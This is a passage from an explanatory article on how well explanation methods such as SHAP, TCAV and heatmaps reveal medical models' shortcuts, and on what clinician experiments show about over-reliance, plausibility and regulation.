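If 20% of patients have had the test, the baseline risk is 10%. The SHAP value for lactate is +20 percentage points for every tested patient and −5 for every other patient. Lactate comes top of the ranking, which would seem right to an intensive-care doctor. The attribution is faithful, because the model uses the lactate column. But the prediction only reflects the doctor's existing suspicion, so the model cannot warn of sepsis that nobody has suspected yet.

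A plot of the SHAP values against the lactate results would show that the model treats normal and high results alike, because all of them would be at +20. Replacing a high result with a normal one and running the model again would also show this, because the risk would stay at 30%. The ranking alone would not show it.

The same reasoning applies to the sedatives in the earlier model of *E. coli* infections and to the nurse's note that the family will collect the patient tomorrow. Judging whether such an input is a leak requires knowing when it entered the record and who decided to enter it, and SHAP receives neither.

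### Finding a shortcut and ruling one out

In the COVID-19 and visual concept ranking studies, an explanation pointed to a suspicious signal, and editing the image confirmed that the model responded to it. An explanation that shows only sensible features is much weaker evidence that a model does not rely on such a signal.

A model can use signs of the disease and a shortcut together. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite an audit of five dermatology classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues. The classifiers used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. An auditor who tested only for pigmentation would have found that the classifiers used it, and might not have looked for the other signals.

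Another reason is that the shortcut may have no name. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (2020) examined seven artefacts, including ink, rulers and dark corners. The network detected some of them through a single feature, an oval outline, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. A concept list with "ink" and "lesion border" but not "oval outline" would split this feature between a shortcut and a clinical sign.

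TCAV can also miss a concept that is on the list of concepts it tests. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to recognise one clinical sign each, such as abnormal blood vessels, so the correct answer was known. TCAV identified the right sign for 11 of them, but for none of the four transformers. For a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses, which had nothing real to learn, TCAV's strongest effect was 83% as large as for a typical melanoma classifier.

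Editing images with a generative model identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers. But changing one sign often changed others, and classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses could also give statistically significant results. The study's seven concepts were all clinical signs, not artefacts, so the study does not measure how well either method finds shortcuts. Rahman and colleagues cite a separate study by Adebayo and colleagues in which common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a shortcut the researchers had planted.

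Finding no shortcut may be only weak evidence that a model doesn't use one. For a rough calculation, suppose one in three models uses a shortcut, and a method finds listed shortcuts 11 times out of 16 and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model uses a shortcut falls from 33% to 14%. If the shortcut is not on the list, the method cannot find it, and the probability stays at 33%.

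Ruling out a shortcut requires a test that varies the shortcut while the disease stays the same. ICON's low score for the microscope frame was convincing only because the researchers had kept such frames out of the training data. Winkler and colleagues' paired photographs could have ruled out the commercial network's reliance on ink, but not on rulers, which required a second study of the same lesions.

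## How clinicians respond to sound and faulty explanations

Clinicians often judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they already believe. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 15 German professionals who treat heart patients, most of them cardiologists. Each saw the same patient case, in which a model had used seven blood measurements to estimate the risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure. A SHAP plot gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a marker that rises when the heart is under strain. One cardiologist approved because this "matches what I would have guessed at first glance".

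Ten of the 15 said the SHAP plot matched their experience, and 12 ranked SHAP first of three methods. The other two were counterfactual explanations, which list changes to the measurements that would alter the prediction, and Anchors, which gives a short rule with one or two thresholds.

These ratings measure plausibility, because the cardiologist compared the plot with medical knowledge rather than with the model. If the model had relied on sodium and a software fault had swapped the labels for sodium and NT-proBNP, the plot would have looked just as convincing. The participants also had little chance to reject a bad explanation, because two senior cardiologists had already checked the examples for plausibility and each participant saw only one example of each method.

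A familiar ranking can also lead clinicians to misread an explanation. One cardiologist would have used the SHAP plot to help decide drug doses, although a SHAP value doesn't show what would happen if a measurement changed. Participants were more wary of the counterfactuals, which describe changes explicitly. One warned that a suggestion to raise haemoglobin might lead someone to wrongly give a transfusion.

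In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items. The averages ranged from 3.60 to 4.60, with high marks for agreement with clinical experience. The paper rightly cautions that these scores are not evidence of clinical benefit. Researchers need to show clinicians some incorrect advice to test whether explanations protect patients.

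### Heatmaps that revealed a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues did this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

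Each participant assessed two patients without help and six with a model's ratings. The ratings came from a standard model for three of the six patients, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone.

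According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood them would have had a good reason to ignore the advice. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and the results relative to that were:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
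|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

Calculated from unrounded figures, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment does not rule out a protective effect. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate with the biased model than on their own.

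This result is strong evidence against using heatmaps as a safety check at the bedside, because the heatmaps did point to the fault. One likely reason is that colour over the bones shows only where the model found its signal. The clinician still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

The experiment did not test SHAP plots of health records, and its result may not carry over to them. A bar labelled "age 85" would show the same bias in words. Clinicians might notice the bias more easily, or they might find it reasonable because pneumonia is common in old age.

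### SHAP makes advice more persuasive

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested SHAP with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each patient, saw the system's advice and then decided again. Every clinician saw the advice in three forms: the result alone, with SHAP, and with both SHAP and a clinical interpretation.

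The researchers measured how far the clinicians moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − initial decision) / (advice − initial decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends six, and the surgeon changes the order to four. The weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the surgeon ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means that the surgeon adopted it completely. Averages over all 63 clinicians were:

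| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (maximum 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability (maximum 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP made the advice more persuasive, and the clinical interpretation added about as much again. The effect varied between departments. In emergency medicine, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the interpretation. In surgical departments, it was 0.48 without SHAP, 0.50 with SHAP and 0.58 with the interpretation, and the differences were not significant. These groups were small, with about 14 and 20 clinicians.

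Weight of advice and the questionnaires on trust and usability measure how clinicians respond to the system, not whether their decisions become more accurate. If the patient in the example needed only two units, the surgeon's first decision was right and the advice made the final decision worse, but the weight of advice would still be 0.5. A rise from 0.50 to 0.73 is good if the system is usually better than the clinician, but it is still bad for every patient for whom the system is wrong.

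The clinical interpretation needs a separate faithfulness check, because a fluent sentence about a patient's haemoglobin can persuade a doctor even if the model didn't use haemoglobin in the way the sentence describes.

A smaller experiment, with ten experienced clinicians, did include wrong predictions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with a decision-tree explanation called AraucanaXAI and with a Bayesian network, for a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need to go into hospital. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that the clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

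That is a warning about over-reliance, the tendency to follow a model when it is wrong. But it doesn't show that SHAP caused the over-reliance, because clinicians might have agreed just as often with the prediction alone. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a model's output made no significant difference to clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

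### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

The explanations in the blood-product experiment were all meant to be sound. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) also gave clinicians false explanations without telling them that some were false. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The explanations use the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, a relative of SHAP that assigns values to pairs of features as well as individual features.

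Eight clinicians, four junior and four more experienced, chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the recommended dose in the second, and saw the dose and its explanation in the third. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
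| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Error was significantly lower with the explanation than with no help, but not significantly lower than with the dose alone. The improvement came mainly from the junior clinicians, although confidence rose in both groups. The rounds ran in a fixed order, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the same cases again.

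For ten cases, the researchers then kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation so that each contribution was matched to the wrong feature. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

This shows that the clinicians read the explanations and did not simply take comfort from having one. There is weaker evidence that the false explanations led to worse doses, because the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who rightly became less confident after reading a false explanation would have lowered the score.

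The shuffled explanations were also unfaithful and implausible, which makes them easier to catch. An explanation that looks right but misdescribes the model, like the coloured lung in the invented X-ray example, is more dangerous. Ten cases with obviously wrong explanations provide little evidence of how clinicians would respond to a plausible one that misdescribes the model.

Some of the study's "correct" explanations may even be of the dangerous kind. The researchers added penalties to the calculation so that the explanations would follow medical rules. In one patient, the lunchtime insulin dose had fallen from 6 units to 3 and blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next dose, which a doctor would consider wrong. With the penalties, the explanation showed it raising the dose.

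The penalties changed the explanation but not the insulin model. If the model did lower the dose in response to that combination, the original explanation showed a real fault that the new one omitted. After the changes, experts rated 74.3% of the explanation items as fully correct, up from 52.5%. They judged the items against medical knowledge, so the rise shows that the explanations became more plausible, but not whether they became more or less faithful to the model.

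### Unsafe advice in intensive care

A research group at Imperial College London ran two experiments on drug doses for sepsis. In the first, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw the medical data alone, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation.

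The explanation was a simple ranking, made without SHAP or LIME, of the five features that best matched the patient to a group of similar patients. The AI recommendation alone shifted the prescribed fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from the dose prescribed using only the medical data. With the explanation added, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation.

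Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires as evidence of how explanations affect doctors' decisions. The experiment could not measure accuracy, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients.

In the second experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician treated six patients while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The AI recommendation was safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two.

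A large screen showed the recommendation with four explanations: the expected advantage over other doses, the predicted effect on mortality, the most important features, and the most influential past cases. Again, none was SHAP or LIME.

Physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. They also looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place), compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. The physicians seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge, not from the explanations.

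That conclusion is tentative, partly because the sample was too small to detect a moderate difference in attention to the explanations. The researchers also used the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so nobody could have told safe advice from unsafe by the explanations alone. The experiment therefore shows how physicians behave when explanations contain no warning, while Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations that did.

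### Sonographers and neurosurgeons

Average results can hide clinicians who do worse with an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps to match parts of each image to parts of earlier images of fetuses whose age was known.

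The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second fall was not significant. With the explanation, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days.

Neither age, experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve, whereas the intensive-care doctors' ratings did not match their behaviour. There were exceptions among the ten participants. The one whose error rose most said it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion.

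Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a measure of appropriate reliance based on whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate and whether the clinician then moved towards the model, rather than on agreement alone. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 34 and the true age is 33. Moving towards 34 is appropriate because the model is closer. If the true age is 31, the same move counts as over-reliance.

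The measure is based on the decision to rely on the model, not the accuracy of the final estimate. In the second case, a sonographer who moved from 30 to 31 would be exactly right but still count as over-reliant. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without the explanation and 69.2% with it, not a significant difference. Confidence rose slightly at each stage.

The task was artificial, because sonographers normally measure the head rather than judge age by eye. Because the stages came in a fixed order, practice could also explain some of the improvement. Still, the variation between people suggests that a hospital could misjudge an explanation if it looks only at the average effect.

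Ud Din and colleagues describe a larger reader study of ordinary heatmaps, which had similar results. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap made with SmoothGrad. The final gain of 0.8 percentage points was not significant, and amounts to about seven of 875 readings if every surgeon read every scan. Surgeons sometimes changed their decisions after seeing the heatmap, and 31% of those changes were for the worse.

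This design separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation, which the test of the anaesthesia system Prescience did not do. Almost all the benefit came from the prediction.

### Explanations that make clinicians compare

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, nearly all involving medical images. The results depended on what the researchers measured. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

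The evidence is weak overall. In 65% of the studies, ten or fewer clinicians took part, and the review rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 45 emergency physicians received COVID-19 predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. In another, increasingly detailed explanations made 28 clinicians' breast cancer diagnoses less accurate.

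A larger experiment tested over-reliance with 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so badly computed heatmaps cannot explain this result.

Both studies that found a safety benefit gave clinicians something to compare. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the system. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians think more actively than looking at a coloured region does. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two small studies are not enough to establish it.

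Very little of this evidence concerns SHAP, LIME or TCAV. Among the reviewed studies that considered over-reliance, one used SHAP (the COVID-19 study with ten clinicians) and none used LIME or TCAV. The main result for LIME comes from an experiment with 118 people, who understood and trusted counterfactual images more than LIME's explanations. They were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors would respond.

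The evidence on TCAV is mostly about what clinicians prefer. Five gastroenterologists found concept-based explanations more clinically relevant than heatmaps, and seven readers of prostate MRI scans responded well to an interactive system that used concepts. Neither study tested whether clinicians would notice a concept score that misrepresented the network.

### Should hospitals insist on explanations?

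One sonographer told Nicolson and colleagues that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam defended a similar position in 2021 in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They recommend "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues) as a more direct way to achieve the goals people associate with explanations. This means testing a model both on new patients from the population used to develop it and on patients from elsewhere.

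*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) makes the same case for risk models. It argues that clinicians can hardly avoid reading explanations as statements about causes. As a result, they may trust a poor model because its explanation confirms what they believe, or dismiss a good one because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. The paper proposes basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether using a model improves decisions.

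Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare: to Explain, to Predict, or to Describe?*, give an example of the second error. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model did well on 100,000 new simulated patients, with an AUC of 0.80 and accurate probabilities. But the SHAP plot looked wrong. Older patients had lower predicted risks, smoking hardly mattered, and an insulin prescription was the strongest predictor, although insulin did not cause kidney disease in the simulation.

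Each result had a cause other than a fault in the model. Age and kidney disease both made admission more likely, so younger inpatients were more likely to have the disease. High blood pressure already carried the information from smoking. Insulin was a proxy for diabetes, which was not among the inputs. A doctor who judged the model by the plot would have rejected it even though it worked well for inpatients, and a doctor who acted on the plot might have stopped a patient's insulin.

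*Prescribing a dose of transparency* recommends models that people can read directly where these perform well enough, because their explanations are more faithful. But Carriero and colleagues point out that such models also learn associations, and readers can mistake their coefficients for causes just as easily.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* takes the other side of the dispute. It distinguishes between not understanding how training produced a model's internal numbers and not understanding why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. Validation resolves neither problem, so a hospital can know that a model is right for nine patients in ten without knowing why it scored one patient as high risk.

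Suppose someone enters a potassium level of 40 instead of 4.0, and the predicted risk of death jumps. A validation study would not help the doctor on duty find the mistake, but a SHAP plot would, because the bar for potassium would be enormous. A range check on the input would catch this error more reliably. For subtler errors, *Prescribing a dose of transparency* argues that explanations let clinicians compare a model's output with their own knowledge and decide when to override it.

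The experiments so far give little support to the argument that explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. For that to work, the clinician must notice the fault in the explanation and then reject the advice. With the biased pneumonia model, heatmaps that showed the fault did not prevent most of the harm. The case for explanations is stronger during development, when an engineer has time to investigate a suspicious signal by editing images or changing the data. DeGrave and colleagues found in this way that models were relying on X-ray markers and the patient's shoulders.

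Validation can also miss faults, because a model that relies on a shortcut, such as the presence of a chest tube, can perform well at every hospital. Developers therefore have good reason to use both validation and explanations to look for faults. Whether to show explanations to clinicians is a separate decision, which should depend on evidence that seeing them improves clinicians' decisions, including when the model is wrong.

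### What regulators ask for

US and EU law calls for understanding but does not specify how to achieve it. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly. Nicolson and colleagues note that the Act mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account. The Act does not prescribe SHAP, heatmaps or any other technique.

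In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption. According to the University of Michigan's account of the pneumonia experiment, the Food and Drug Administration has also called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

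A developer could meet much of this need without feature attributions by stating which inputs the model uses, which patients it was tested on and where it performs badly. For the pneumonia model, a warning that it overdiagnoses people over 80 might have been more useful than an explanation that highlighted their bones, though the experiment did not compare the two.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that evidence does not support the assumption that any explanation makes a system safer. Nicolson and colleagues want regulators to assess both the algorithm's accuracy and how explanations affect different users. Timing makes this difficult, according to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Developers must demonstrate transparency to get a system certified, but hospitals generally cannot test it in live care until it is certified. Researchers can run simulations earlier and include wrong advice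 and misleading explanations without putting patients at risk.
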